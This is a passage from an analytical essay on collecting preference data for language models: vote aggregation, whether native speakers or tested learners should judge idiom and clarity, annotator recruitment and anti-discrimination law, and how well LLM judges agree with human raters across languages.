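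Ordinary preference training neither keeps people apart nor lets anyone choose the jury. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what it does instead. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the data that the reward model sees, such as who the annotator was. They proved that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry ranks replies by their Borda count, a score from an old voting system. The Borda count of a reply is essentially its average chance of beating another reply:

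Borda(a) = average over the other replies b of P(a beats b).

This can produce a winner that most people like less than another reply. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a relaxed reply to a plain one, and a plain one to a formal one. The other 40% rank plain first, formal second and relaxed last. The relaxed reply beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The plain reply beats the relaxed one 40% of the time and the formal one every time, so its count is 0.7 and it wins. Without the formal reply, the relaxed one would have won.

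This may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks the plain reply last. But the outcome depends on which other replies are in the dataset, and annotators can sometimes influence it by misreporting their preferences.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves wealthier users a little time but could deprive poorer students of the chance to afford college. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone. Averaging numerical ratings would account for strength of feeling, but it would also give more influence to people with extreme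 views.

One method estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people judge the reply differently, though it does not show who disagrees or why.

Hidden context can also be the question that annotators were answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with reward models trained on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The test prompts were designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness votes preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, one trained only on the helpfulness votes 52%, and one trained on both 25%. An overall verdict on two replies mixes criteria in a similar way.

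### Weighting the replies about sunlight

Suppose five annotators compare the two replies about sunlight and answer four separate questions. Reply A is idiomatic but wrong, and reply B is awkward but right. Two annotators are native speakers and three are later learners, one of whom is a retired physics teacher.

For accuracy, looking up the figure would be better than any vote, but if votes are used, the weights should come from a test of scientific facts. Say the teacher gets 95% right and the other four get 60%, which gives weights of 2.94 for the teacher and 0.41 for each of the others. If those four all choose A because it sounds confident, their weights total only 1.62, so the teacher's vote for B wins.

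Weights for judgments of idiom should come from a test of idiom. If the native speakers choose correctly 90% of the time and the learners 65%, their weights are 2.20 and 0.62. Both native speakers and one learner choose A, which totals 5.0, and the other two learners choose B, which totals 1.2.

| Question | How to weight the votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more accurate? | By score on a test of scientific facts | B, by 2.9 to 1.6 |
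| Which is more idiomatic? | By score on a test of idiom | A, by 5.0 to 1.2 |
| Which is easier to understand? | By how well the panel represents the intended readers | Depends on the readers |
| Which has the better tone? | Equally within each group, with the groups reported separately | May differ between groups |

Clarity falls somewhere between fact and taste. Whether a particular reader understands a reply is a fact, and a project can check it by asking that reader a question about the content. But a reply that is clear to a native speaker may be hard for someone still learning English. If most of the intended readers are learners, learners should have most of the votes on clarity.

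Adding up the totals for accuracy and idiom would be a mistake. A leads by 3.8 on idiom and B by 1.3 on accuracy, so A would win overall, but only because the panel gave stronger evidence about idiom. Log-odds measure how sure we can be of an answer, so the project has to decide separately how much each question matters. If it puts accuracy first when a user asks for a number, B wins, and the votes for A on idiom can still help train the model to write better English.

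## Should native speakers set the standard?

Giving native speakers the last word on idiom, as in the sunlight example, makes them the anchor for that question. The argument for doing so has three premises:

- A model's output should read the way the community that uses the language writes.
- Native speakers notice departures from that usage better than anyone else does.
- Training may reward errors that annotators miss.

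The experiments on grammar and signing mostly support the second premise. But all three premises concern form (whether the wording is normal in the language), not usefulness (whether a reply gives its readers what they need). A project can give one group authority over form and another authority over usefulness, and some objections to using native speakers as the anchor apply only if they get both.

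### How training can reward a missed error

Missed errors weaken the preference a reward model learns from the votes, but they do not reverse it on their own. In the earlier figures for idiom, native speakers choose the more idiomatic reply 90% of the time and learners choose it 65% of the time, which gives that reply a Bradley–Terry lead of 2.20 points among native speakers and 0.62 among learners.

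A small lead is easily lost, though. Suppose both groups like longer answers, and the unidiomatic reply gains one point for being longer. If the two effects add up, the idiomatic reply still leads by 1.20 points among native speakers but trails by 0.38 among learners. Training on the learners' votes would then reward the unidiomatic reply, even though no learner preferred the unidiomatic phrase itself.

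In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked for signs that annotators' English had passed into a model. Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators to AI developers, closed its platform in Nigeria between Meta's releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. From these dates and Meta's links with Scale AI, Chooi inferred that Nigerians had probably helped to train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1.

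Chooi collected text from each model before and after post-training, the stage that includes preference training, and counted how often each pair of adjacent words occurred. The Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD) measures how far apart two such sets of frequencies are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. For each version of a model, Chooi calculated

D = JSD(model, American English) − JSD(model, Nigerian English).

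A higher D means the model's English is closer to Nigerian English, relative to American English. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had similar values before post-training. Post-training raised D for Llama 2 and lowered it, by a smaller amount, for Llama 3.1. Llama 2 also came to favour forms such as "it is" over "it's", which fits the formal style that Nigerian schools teach.

There are other possible explanations. The Nigerian corpus contained only writing, while the American one also covers conversation and fiction. The word pairs that were characteristic of both the American corpus and Llama 3.1 included "I was" and "and then", which are common in stories and conversation anywhere. Llama 2 may therefore have become more formal without becoming more Nigerian. Meta may also have changed other parts of post-training between the two models. The study offers some evidence that annotators' tastes can shape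 a model's style, but it does not test whether training rewards mistakes that annotators overlook, because "it is" is not an error.

### Readers who learned the language later

The first premise assumes that the community that writes a language is also the one that reads the output, which is far from true for English. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of English speakers at 1.6 billion and estimates that more than 80% of them do not use Standard American English. That share includes native speakers in countries such as Britain and Australia as well as second-language users, who are generally thought to outnumber native speakers.

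Phrasing that native speakers find natural may not suit later learners. A native speaker would accept both "the kettle's on the blink" and "the kettle isn't working properly", and might find the first livelier. Many learners would understand only the second. If native speakers alone decide which reply is better, they may push a model towards expressions that most of its users have to look up.

In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2025) tested the related question of whether models serve people less well when those people write non-native English. They recruited 124 people in three groups: Western native speakers, who had learned English from native speakers from countries such as the United States or Britain; other native speakers; and non-native speakers. Participants received a task and its intended answer, and wrote text that should lead a model to that answer, such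 as a review of a food product that deserved four stars out of five. The researchers gave the 12,519 prompts to five models and checked whether they produced the intended answers.

On questions with a correct answer, the models in Reusens and colleagues' 2024 preprint did slightly better with Western native speakers' prompts than with those of the other two groups, which had similar results. GPT-4o was right on 95% of the Western native speakers' prompts and 93% of everyone else's, while Claude Sonnet scored 87% with both. On the food reviews, the order was reversed, and GPT-4o scored 77% with Western native speakers and 83% with the others. About 70% of its mistakes on the Western native speakers' reviews were ratings higher than the writer had intended, compared with about half for the other groups.

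An LLM judge rated the quality of the models' longer texts about equally across groups. Telling a model that the writer was non-native, whether or not this was true, lowered its accuracy on the questions with a correct answer. When told this, Claude Sonnet sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Indonesian.

Some of the small gap may come from the prompts rather than from bias in the models. In one task, participants had to write three reasons why "We eat many people" makes no sense, and the third had to be the best. A non-native speaker offered "People can't be eaten" as the second reason and "Eating people is a crime" as the third. GPT-4o chose the second, and a human reader might well have done the same.

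The study also tested whether models understand learners, but not the reverse. A model could understand a learner's question perfectly and still reply in prose that the learner finds hard. Most participants rated their own English at one of the top two levels on the European scale, so the results provide little evidence about people with basic English. The models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

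Someone who wants native speakers to set the standard can still accept that learners' needs count. Both sentences about the kettle are normal English, so native speakers judging form would allow either, and learners could decide which is clearer to them. Native speakers would rule out only wording that their community does not use, such as light that "does its travel". Learners also have a reason to want such wording ruled out, because many of them pick up English from what they read. This defense works as long as annotators judge form and clarity separately. If they give only one overall verdict, native speakers' liking for a lively phrase will count against the plainer reply.

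### Which native speakers?

A project that recruits "native speakers of English" has to decide which English it wants. An annotator from Dublin would accept "hot press", the Irish term for a linen cupboard, but one from Dallas might think it was a mistake. Projects that don't choose a variety will probably end up with American English. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched 21 public post-training datasets for 1,813 pairs of American and British variants, such as different spellings of the same word. American forms were more common in every dataset, and they made up 81% of the matches in the datasets used for preferences, reward models and safety.

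These figures show which forms appear in the data, not which ones annotators preferred. If the models that wrote the replies already used American spelling, it would dominate no matter who judged them, because annotators who see "color" in nearly every reply have little opportunity to choose "colour".

Users may not want a model to write as they do. Oh and colleagues gave linguists who were native speakers of various national Englishes a list of grammatical features recorded in dialects around the world. The linguists said how common each feature was in their own English and whether an AI model should use it. For some varieties, they thought a model should avoid up to 90% of the features. All of them agreed, for example, that people often use "like" as a filler, as in "I am, like, really tired", but that a model shouldn't use it this way.

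The researchers then wrote two versions of a chatbot's replies in six national varieties. One used grammar that the linguists considered right for users, and the other used only grammar that they considered right for a model. Three other native speakers of each variety compared the two:

| Variety | Preferred grammar chosen for a model | Preferred grammar typical of users |
|---|---|---|
| Irish | 99% | 1% |
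| Nigerian | 91% | 8% |
| Philippine | 88% | 5% |
| Australian | 80% | 1% |
| Scottish | 74% | 4% |
| Indian | 53% | 6% |

On average, they preferred the version for a model in 81% of pairs and the version typical of users in 4%. They presumably had no clear preference in the rest, which included about two-fifths of the Indian pairs, so the distinction may matter less there. But each variety had only three judges, so one person's taste could have had a large effect.

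These results complicate the first premise, because how a community writes and how it wants a machine to write are different standards. Native speakers' opinions can also differ from their own usage. *The Case for a Quantitative Approach*, a paper about foreign accents, cites evidence that native speakers may rate features of their own non-standard variety as non-native. Recordings of what people say are therefore better evidence of a dialect than their opinions about it. But their opinions matter more when deciding how a chatbot should address them, even if school taught some of them to look down on the way they speak at home.

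Ugwuanyi (2026) argues in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* that such attitudes affect every stage of building a model. World Englishes is the study of the varieties of English used around the world. Ugwuanyi's main example is the word "delve". In 2024, the American investor Paul Graham wrote that he took "delve" in an email he had received as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and had used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed. Some commentators suggested instead that ChatGPT had picked up the word from Nigerian annotators.

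Ugwuanyi checked this theory against a large collection of online news. The phrase "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then 4.7 times in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. It was most frequent in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria was not near the top. Chooi found "delve" about four times as often in the Nigerian corpus as in the American one, but the Nigerian figure came from just five occurrences. Both findings could be true, since Nigerians may use the word more than Americans do but less than Malaysians. Llama 3.1 also used "delve" more often than Llama 2, which does not fit the idea that Nigerian annotators were responsible.

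For preference data, the reaction to "delve" matters more than its origin. An annotator who shared Graham's view would mark down a reply for using a word that is ordinary in formal English elsewhere, and a project that treated American judgments as the gold label would record the word as a fault. Strict instructions based on Western norms can have the same effect even when none of the annotators are American. Ugwuanyi cites interviews with annotators in countries including India, Kenya and the Philippines, who felt constrained by such instructions.

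The best argument for using native speakers as the standard comes from the DialectLLM study itself. Language models had proposed many of the differences in vocabulary and spelling, and some were wrong. They changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians, who accept "eggplant", and "organize" to "organise" for Canadians, who use the -ize spelling. An earlier method had put "thou" into Irish English, and the Irish annotators rejected the word as archaic. The linguist Maria Kuteeva had a similar result when she asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, as she describes in *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026). According to Ugwuanyi, the rewrite exaggerated the features of Nigerian English and drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin. Catching such mistakes requires people who know the variety well.

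Choosing a variety openly and recruiting people who grew up with it would therefore meet much of the objection, but not all of it, because in some countries most users of the local English did not learn it from birth. Chooi notes that most Nigerians learn English at school and not from their families. A rule that admitted only native speakers would exclude most of the people whose usage makes up Nigerian English. In such countries, the anchor should be proficient users of the variety, regardless of when they started learning it.

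### Judging the writer along with the writing

Unusual wording can affect what native speakers think of the writer as well as the text, as it did in a study of Japanese emails by Orita and colleagues. The study used emails written by learners and versions of the same emails rewritten by native speakers. Each of the 1,536 readers rated the writer of one email from 1 to 5 on nine statements, without knowing who had written it.

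The learners scored 1.11 points lower than native speakers on fluency, 0.57 lower on status and 0.49 lower on solidarity, which included seeming trustworthy and considerate. If a project averaged the three scores into one, almost half of the gap would come from opinions of the writer.

The LLM judges shared this bias. GPT-5.4 marked the learners down by 0.62 points on status, slightly more than the human readers did. The models' explanations could conceal the bias because they seldom mentioned the writer's competence. The human ratings did not differ significantly between learners with different first languages, but all six models' ratings did on at least two of the three scores.

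Prejudice may not explain the whole gap in solidarity, because readers may also have been responding to how considerate the emails were. The emails were written to ask a favour or decline a request, and Japanese has elaborate polite forms for such occasions. The native speakers who rewrote the emails may have made them more considerate as well as more fluent, and Orita and colleagues accept that small differences in register may remain.

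A chatbot's reply also has no human author for annotators to look down on. If awkward Japanese makes native speakers trust a reply less, a company whose customers are native speakers would want to know that. This defence works for trust, which depends partly on how readers feel, but not for accuracy. The stiff reply about sunlight had the right figure, so readers are wrong to distrust it because of its missing articles.

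The study gives a project little reason to prefer learners as annotators, though, since they may be just as hard on other learners.

### A category with blurred edges

Some linguists would abandon the term "native speaker". Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021), in *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, argue that researchers use it for three different things: a person's history with a language, their proficiency in it, and their sense that it is theirs. These often don't match. In one of the paper's illustrative profiles, Amy was born in Hong Kong and moved to Toronto at two. She calls Cantonese her mother tongue but doesn't consider herself fluent in it. English is her strongest language, yet she describes herself as only a near-native speaker.

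Even definitions based only on a person's history conflict. In their study of people who might pass for native speakers of Swedish, Abrahamsson and Hyltenstam counted people as native only if they had spoken only Swedish at home as children, had gone to school only in Swedish and had always lived where most people speak it. By that rule, a lifelong resident of Stockholm who spoke some Finnish with a parent as a child would not be a native speaker of Swedish. Other researchers accept that one person can have several native languages.

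In *The Notion of the Native Speaker Put to the Test*, Vulchanova, Vulchanov and colleagues (2022) describe an extreme case of early exposure to a language without proficiency in it. Children adopted from China at about 13 months old had grown up speaking French. When researchers tested them between the ages of 9 and 17, their brains responded to elements of Chinese like those of native speakers, though they had no conscious memory of the language.

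Cheng and colleagues also consider the term harmful. It treats people who grew up with one language as normal, although much of the world grows up with several, and it can leave multilingual people feeling that they speak no language properly. Race also affects who counts as native. In experiments that paired the same recordings with different faces, listeners rated the speech as more native or less accented when they saw a White face. Cheng and colleagues recommend naming the trait that matters to a study, such as the order in which people learned their languages or how comfortable they are judging sentences. In *Finding our ROLE*, Namboodiripad, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) again argued against such labels, which they say make varied groups look uniform and bias educational and clinical assessments.

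Others would keep the term but define it better. Vulchanova and colleagues describe one proposal to treat it as a matter of degree, with some people as more central examples than others. On this view, unclear cases like Amy's don't make the category useless, just as people of average height don't make "tall" meaningless. Research on age of acquisition supports this, since groups defined by early exposure differ on average in the errors they notice.

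But an average difference doesn't show whether a particular annotator knows the idiom, and testing them is a more direct way to find out than asking which language they learned as a child. Native speakers can even disagree about who sounds native. In another study that Vulchanova and colleagues discuss, Austrians listened to other Austrians who had lived for years in an English-speaking country. The speakers sounded less native to listeners who spoke only German than to listeners who also spoke English.

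A test still involves native speakers, because somebody has to decide which answers are correct, and for idiom that depends on how the community uses the language. This suggests separating the first two premises. The community's usage can set the standard, while anyone who knows that usage well enough can apply it, including a translator who learned the language at 25. For a language with few written records, however, asking people who grew up with it may be the only practical way to find out the usage.

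### Who should have authority over machine signing?

Signed languages are harder to fit into this argument because native signers are a small minority of the people who sign and may follow partly different rules. Zorzi and colleagues ask how native signing could be the basis for teaching materials, standardisation or tests if it is in effect a minority language within the signing community. They still want native signers to have an important place in research, but recommend separate baselines for native and non-native signers.

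Some researchers describe deaf people who learned to sign after infancy as "new signers". The term comes from research on "new speakers", who learn a minority language outside the home, often as part of an effort to revive it. Zorzi and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of German Sign Language in which many non-native participants called themselves "authentic signers". In their view, a person could become one by being born into the deaf community or by choosing to join it. The researchers call these routes "Deaf aristocracy" and "Deaf meritocracy".

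Being an authentic signer in this sense is about belonging. It doesn't make anyone better at noticing a wrong mouth movement, but it matters to the question of who should decide how machines sign. Many deaf people learned to sign late partly because professionals had advised their parents to concentrate on speech. Cheng and colleagues object to calling these people's upbringing inadequate without mentioning the policies behind it. Refusing them a say in machine signing because they started late would penalise them again for a decision that others made.

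Deaf signers also depend on an avatar's signing in a way that hearing developers do not. If an avatar at a station signs the wrong platform, a hearing passenger can listen to the loudspeaker, but a deaf passenger cannot. Developers who cannot sign may not notice the mistake, and automatic measures of image quality may not detect it. These are good reasons to give deaf people authority, but they apply to new signers as much as to native signers.

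The case for native signers in particular concerns form. The Polish late learners often overlooked facial errors. If annotators like them set the standard, developers could drop facial grammar without losing many votes. Deaf children would be most at risk if schools began to use machine signing, because many of them see little fluent signing elsewhere and might learn the reduced version.

Deaf signers as a whole are better placed than native signers alone to judge whether signing is useful. Suppose that an avatar using Catalan Sign Language tells passengers to board "the train that the express overtakes". Native signers might approve the sentence as grammatical, but people who learned to sign later tended to misread sentences of this kind, so some of them might board the express. Only a test with later learners would reveal the problem. Signing "The express overtakes a train. Board that train"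 should avoid it, and native signers could check that the new version is grammatical.

Native signers are better at noticing errors, but that gives them no special right to decide for everyone else who signs whether the station should use an avatar at all.

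## How should a project recruit, test and report its annotators?

A project that gives one group authority over form and another over usefulness must recruit both groups and check that each can do its job. Many multilingual projects simply hire native speakers. MENLO, Meta's dataset covering 47 language varieties, is one of the more careful examples.

### How MENLO chose its annotators

Whitehouse and colleagues hired their local native speakers through outside recruitment services and screened more than 1,000 people with test items before giving them real work. The experts who supplied gold answers also gave the other annotators feedback.

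At least three annotators rated each pair of replies from 1 to 5, and the dataset has 6,423 pairs and 81,014 annotations. Rubrics described what to look for in each of the four dimensions, which included fluency and local factual accuracy. For example, a reply counted as helpful in tone only if it followed the user's instructions and sounded caring.

The team refined these instructions after a pilot in five languages that the researchers spoke. Even they struggled to agree on whether a reply suited the local culture. In the pilot, 75% of pairs of ratings for local tone were within one point of each other. For the same languages, this rose to 84% in the final dataset, although Italian fell from 79% to 71%. The prompts, guidelines, software and annotators all changed between the two rounds, so it is unclear which change helped most.

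### What an agreement of 0.84 means

The headline figure for MENLO is a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. Alpha compares how much annotators disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance).

The agreement scale works like kappa's, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. MENLO's figure is high for ratings of this kind, as PARIKSHA, a similar dataset in ten Indian languages, reached 0.54. MENLO's result suggests that another panel of screened native speakers using the same rubrics would give similar ratings.

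Across the whole dataset, 80% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other, so a fifth were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This is hard to reconcile with the reported alpha, which suggests closer agreement. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.20, so the average squared difference between two ratings picked at random is 2 × 1.20², or 2.88. If a fifth of the pairs of ratings of the same reply differ by two points or more, the average squared difference across all such pairs is at least 0.2 × 4, or 0.8. The usual alpha for numerical ratings could then be no higher than 1 − 0.8/2.88, or about 0.72. Perhaps the researchers used another version of alpha or calculated the two figures from different sets of ratings.

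Even if the agreement figure of 0.84 were accurate, it wouldn't show how later learners would have rated the replies, because none took part. They might have given the same ratings, in which case the project excluded many capable people for no benefit, or they might have rated unidiomatic replies a point higher. Measuring agreement also can't detect an error that every annotator misses.

Some of the agreement between annotators comes from the procedure. Screening removes people whose answers differ from the key, and feedback from an expert draws the rest towards that expert's view. This makes ratings more consistent but may also remove a reasonable minority opinion. Rubrics also increase agreement by narrowing the question. Two annotators can agree that a reply uses conversational language and encourages the user to respond, both of which count towards an engaging tone, even if one annotator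 finds the reply tiresome.

### What other datasets require

Several other projects have collected preferences in multiple languages or in a language other than English. *mR3* (2025) describes two of the largest sources, HelpSteer3-Preference and the votes from Arena. *IndoPref* (2025) introduces an Indonesian dataset. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the design of MultiPref, which is useful for comparison even though the dataset is only in English.

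| Dataset | Languages | Who judges | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENLO | 47 varieties | Screened native speakers from the region | Fluency, tone, local tone or local factual accuracy |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 13 | People fluent in the language, with relevant expertise for some tasks | Overall preference, with a reason |
| Arena | 126 | Any visitor | Overall preference |
| IndoPref | Indonesian | Two independent groups of native speakers | Relevance, fluency and overall preference |
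| Basque contest | Basque | Speakers of any level, who report their own proficiency | Content and language, with an overall verdict if these conflict |
| MultiPref | English | For each pair, two people with a relevant graduate degree and two crowd workers | Helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference |

Arena has few votes in most of its languages. In a release of about 140,000 votes, English accounts for 52%, Polish for 10%, Russian for 7% and Chinese for 5%. The remaining 122 languages average about 300 votes each, too few to split by the voters' background even if everyone had reported it.

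MultiPref has the most useful design, because two defined groups judge every pair and the dataset keeps each person's answers. A project could do the same with native speakers and later learners. IndoPref also has two groups, but both are native speakers, so comparing them can show only how repeatable their judgments are.

Some researchers avoid collecting preferences. *CAPO* (2025) points out that several earlier multilingual preference datasets were never released. Its method takes machine translations that people have corrected and treats the corrected version as preferred and the original as rejected. The corrector's judgment therefore anchors the data, although they were never asked to choose between answers, and any awkward phrase they left in place becomes part of the preferred answer.

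### Five ways to select annotators

A project can ask people whether they are native speakers, when they started, how long they have used the language or what certificates they hold. It can also test them. Each method misses something:

| Criterion | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Self-declared native speaker | Loss of the language later in life, as with many heritage speakers. |
| Age of acquisition | How much of the language people have met since. |
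| Years of use | A late start, which decades of signing did not make up for among late learners of Polish Sign Language. |
| Certified level | Knowledge of idiom, and any change since the exam. Native speakers seldom hold a certificate. |
| Test on planted errors | Whether people notice errors when nobody has told them to look. |

A language certificate can rule out beginners. Above that level it may add little, since intermediate and advanced learners did about equally well in Yoo and colleagues' annotation experiment. The age at which someone began learning a language is more informative for signers than for most users of English, but only if the project also records any language they knew before.

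For judgments of form, the direct test most resembles the annotation work, but it has to be long enough to screen out less accurate annotators. Suppose, as in the sunlight example, that native speakers judge idiom with 90% accuracy and learners with 65%. On a test of 20 pairs with a pass mark of 16, a native speaker has a 96% chance of passing and a learner has a 12% chance. With 40 pairs and a pass mark of 32, the chances are 98% and 3%.

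The test should use mistakes that models actually make in the language, including odd word combinations and missing endings. Candidates working from home could paste the sentences into a chatbot. Hiding a few test pairs among the ordinary ones makes this harder and shows whether people still notice errors when reading for content.

### "Native speakers only" in a job advertisement

Testing is also legally safer, at least in Europe. In *8 AZR 402/15* (2017), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) ruled on an advertisement for office assistants with "German as mother tongue" to help an editor write a book. One applicant, a German citizen who was born in Ukraine and had grown up speaking Russian, heard nothing until he asked seven months later.

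The employer argued that "mother tongue" meant excellent German. The court replied that the employer could easily have asked for "perfect" or "very good" German. It accepted that wanting the work done well was a legitimate aim, but the employer had not shown that only a native speaker could do it. The requirement was therefore indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin, and the applicant received €3,200.

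Two of the employer's other arguments matter to annotation projects. The employer said a student job agency had placed the advertisement, but the court held the employer responsible for the agency's wording. A project that recruits through an outside service could be in the same position. The employer also pointed out that it had hired other people from immigrant families, but the court found that this did not rebut the presumption of discrimination.

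Under the court's ruling, an employer could justify such a requirement only if no milder method would work. A language test is an obvious milder method, so a project that could have tested people would struggle to defend the restriction. The case concerned employees, but many annotators are contractors, whose protection depends on the country and the contract.

Other European sources mostly agree. The *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* describes an Austrian case in which a court accepted that a graphic designer needed some German but not that it had to be the designer's mother tongue. In *Language discrimination*, a written question to the European Commission, Staes (2002) quotes the Commission's view that the phrase "native speaker" "is not acceptable, under any circumstances", although the Commission did not want to ban it from advertisements. Britain's public advisory service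 Acas recommends in *Advertising a job* that employers name the language and not the nationality, as in "German-speaking sales rep". A British employment solicitor told VICE that asking for "native English" can be indirect discrimination, although employers may try to show that the job requires it.

The position in the United States is less settled. Under an archived fact sheet from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, employers may require fluency only if the job needs it. The law firm Winston & Strawn, summarizing the agency's guidance, adds that employers should decide the level of fluency case by case. But the agency is now stepping back from cases about neutral rules that happen to disadvantage one group, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke in *EEOC's 2026 National Enforcement Plan and Related Actions* (2026). The federal ban on discrimination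 by national origin has not changed, and state laws still apply.

An advertisement could ask for "excellent written Polish, including everyday idiom" and say that applicants will take a test. If too few native speakers apply to allow a useful comparison, the project can advertise in more places where they are likely to see it, and does not need to close the job to everyone else.

### A workable procedure

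The following steps let a project use native speakers' knowledge without assuming that every native speaker has it:

1. Ask separate questions about accuracy, grammar and idiom, clarity, and tone. If the project also needs an overall verdict, ask for it last.
2. Test every applicant on each question they will answer. For accuracy and idiom, use pairs with a known answer. For clarity, ask about the content of a reply. Tone has no right answer, so show some pairs twice and check whether people are consistent.
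3. Collect language histories after selecting people, and explain that the answers will not affect their work.
4. Have every group judge a shared set of replies, and divide the rest of the work as usual.
5. Keep each person's answers under a code number, including answers that the majority rejected.
6. Publish the results for each group next to the combined result, and state any weights used to combine them.

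Every pair in the shared set needs judgments from at least six native speakers and six later learners, so that the project can divide each group into two panels of three and compare their majority answers. Suppose two panels of native speakers choose different winners on 8% of pairs, two panels of learners on 10%, and a native panel and a learner panel on 15%. Ordinary noise would explain most of that 15%, and language background might explain the remaining five to seven points.

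The margin of error on the 15% is about four points with 300 shared pairs, but seven with 100, which would hide the difference. The set should include plenty of close calls, because both groups will choose the same winner when one reply is plainly worse. Each group should rotate the judging among more than six people, so that one unusually strict person does not represent all learners.

At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per preference, this comparison would cost at least $3,600 per language if twelve people each judged 300 pairs, or about $170,000 for MENLO's 47 varieties. A smaller project could run it only in languages that its models still write badly, where the groups are most likely to disagree.

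### What to record

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist that asks researchers to document how they selected annotators, along with the annotators' language competence, subject expertise, pay and conflicts of interest. To compare groups by language background, a project needs a few more details:

| Spoken or written language | Signed language |
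|---|---|
| Age at first regular contact, and whether at home, at school or after moving | Age at first regular contact, and whether at home, at school or later |
| Other languages learned in childhood | Any language fully accessible before signing, and how well the person knows it |
| Variety, such as Irish or Nigerian English | Sign language and regional variety |
| Hours of use in a typical week now | Hours of signing in a typical week now |
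| Education and subject expertise | Education, including whether the school used signing |
| Test score for each question | Test score for each question, with hand and face errors separate |
| | Whether the person is deaf, hard of hearing or hearing |
| | Whether parents signed, and from what age |

The last two rows separate people whom the label "native signer" lumps together, such as deaf and hearing children of deaf parents.

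Published records should use broad bands, such as "started at 6–12", instead of exact ages. A deaf woman who started Catalan Sign Language at seven and teaches chemistry may be the only person who fits that description, and others in a small signing community would recognise her. The project can keep the exact ages privately for its own analysis.

### LLM judges as substitutes

A project might use an LLM judge to save money on human annotators, but the judge will reproduce the preferences of the people whose answers trained it. In the project with ten native speakers and ninety later learners, a judge tuned to match the majority vote would rate the awkward but correct reply about sunlight higher, while one tuned only on the native speakers' votes would rate the fluent wrong reply higher.

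Whitehouse and colleagues tested how well a model could replace human raters. They trained a small model on MENLO's human ratings to judge replies, then used its scores to train another copy of the same small model to write better ones. People and a different judge model, also trained on MENLO, then compared replies from before and after this training in ten widely used language varieties.

| | New reply better | Old reply better | Average gain on the 1–5 scale |
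|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 70% | 10% | 0.86 |
| Human annotators | 56% | 35% | 0.36 |

The human and judge evaluations both showed an improvement, but the judge's estimate was more than twice as large, and it missed most of the cases where people preferred the old reply. The researchers suspect that judges reward "a stylistic caricature of native-like quality". Shared training data might also have made the two judges alike, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1's scores showed an even larger gain of 1.16 points across all 47 varieties, and it had no such training.

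People did not check any results in the other 37 varieties, although the judge that guided the training was very unreliable in some of them. In Bengali, it matched the human preference on only 38% of pairs, while choosing at random between a win, a loss and a tie would match on about a third.

Judges do better when they see both replies together. GPT-4.1 matched human preferences on 42% of pairs when it scored each reply alone, and on 59% when it scored them side by side.

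In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) asked 11 models to reproduce the human judgments in JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets. On ratings along a scale, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up easily, but they call this speculative. The experts and non-experts also mostly judged different datasets, so the experts' tasks may have been harder.

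The collection is mainly in English and does not compare native speakers with learners. Its models are also old. GPT-4o, the best of them on average, had a kappa of only 0.34 with human judgments of whether English sentences were acceptable, but current models may do far better.

A newer result comes from *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which examines how models respond to users' false statements. Two native speakers of each of five languages marked phrases that corrected or affirmed the user, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did the same. The table shows kappa between the two people and between the people and the model:

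| Language | Two native speakers | Native speakers and model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yoruba | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The model nearly matched a second person in English but fell well short in Yoruba. Part of the wider gap may come from the method, because annotators outside English started from a set of labels the lead annotator had suggested after reading a machine translation, which would have made their answers more alike. The annotators were also members of the research team or people the team knew.

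Other recent work has found similar results. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges usually matched people more than 85% of the time on whether a model had agreed to write misinformation, but did notably worse in Igbo. Deciding whether a model agreed is much easier than deciding whether a sentence is idiomatic. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a test of five judges in 25 languages, in which kappa averaged about 0.3 and was lower in languages with little training data.

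A project that uses an LLM judge should compare it with people in every language the project covers. It can use the shared set of pairs for this if it keeps them out of the judge's training. For each question, the project would report the judge's agreement with native speakers and with later learners separately. If the judge matches learners on clarity but misses idiom errors that native speakers catch, it could still score clarity while people judge idiom.
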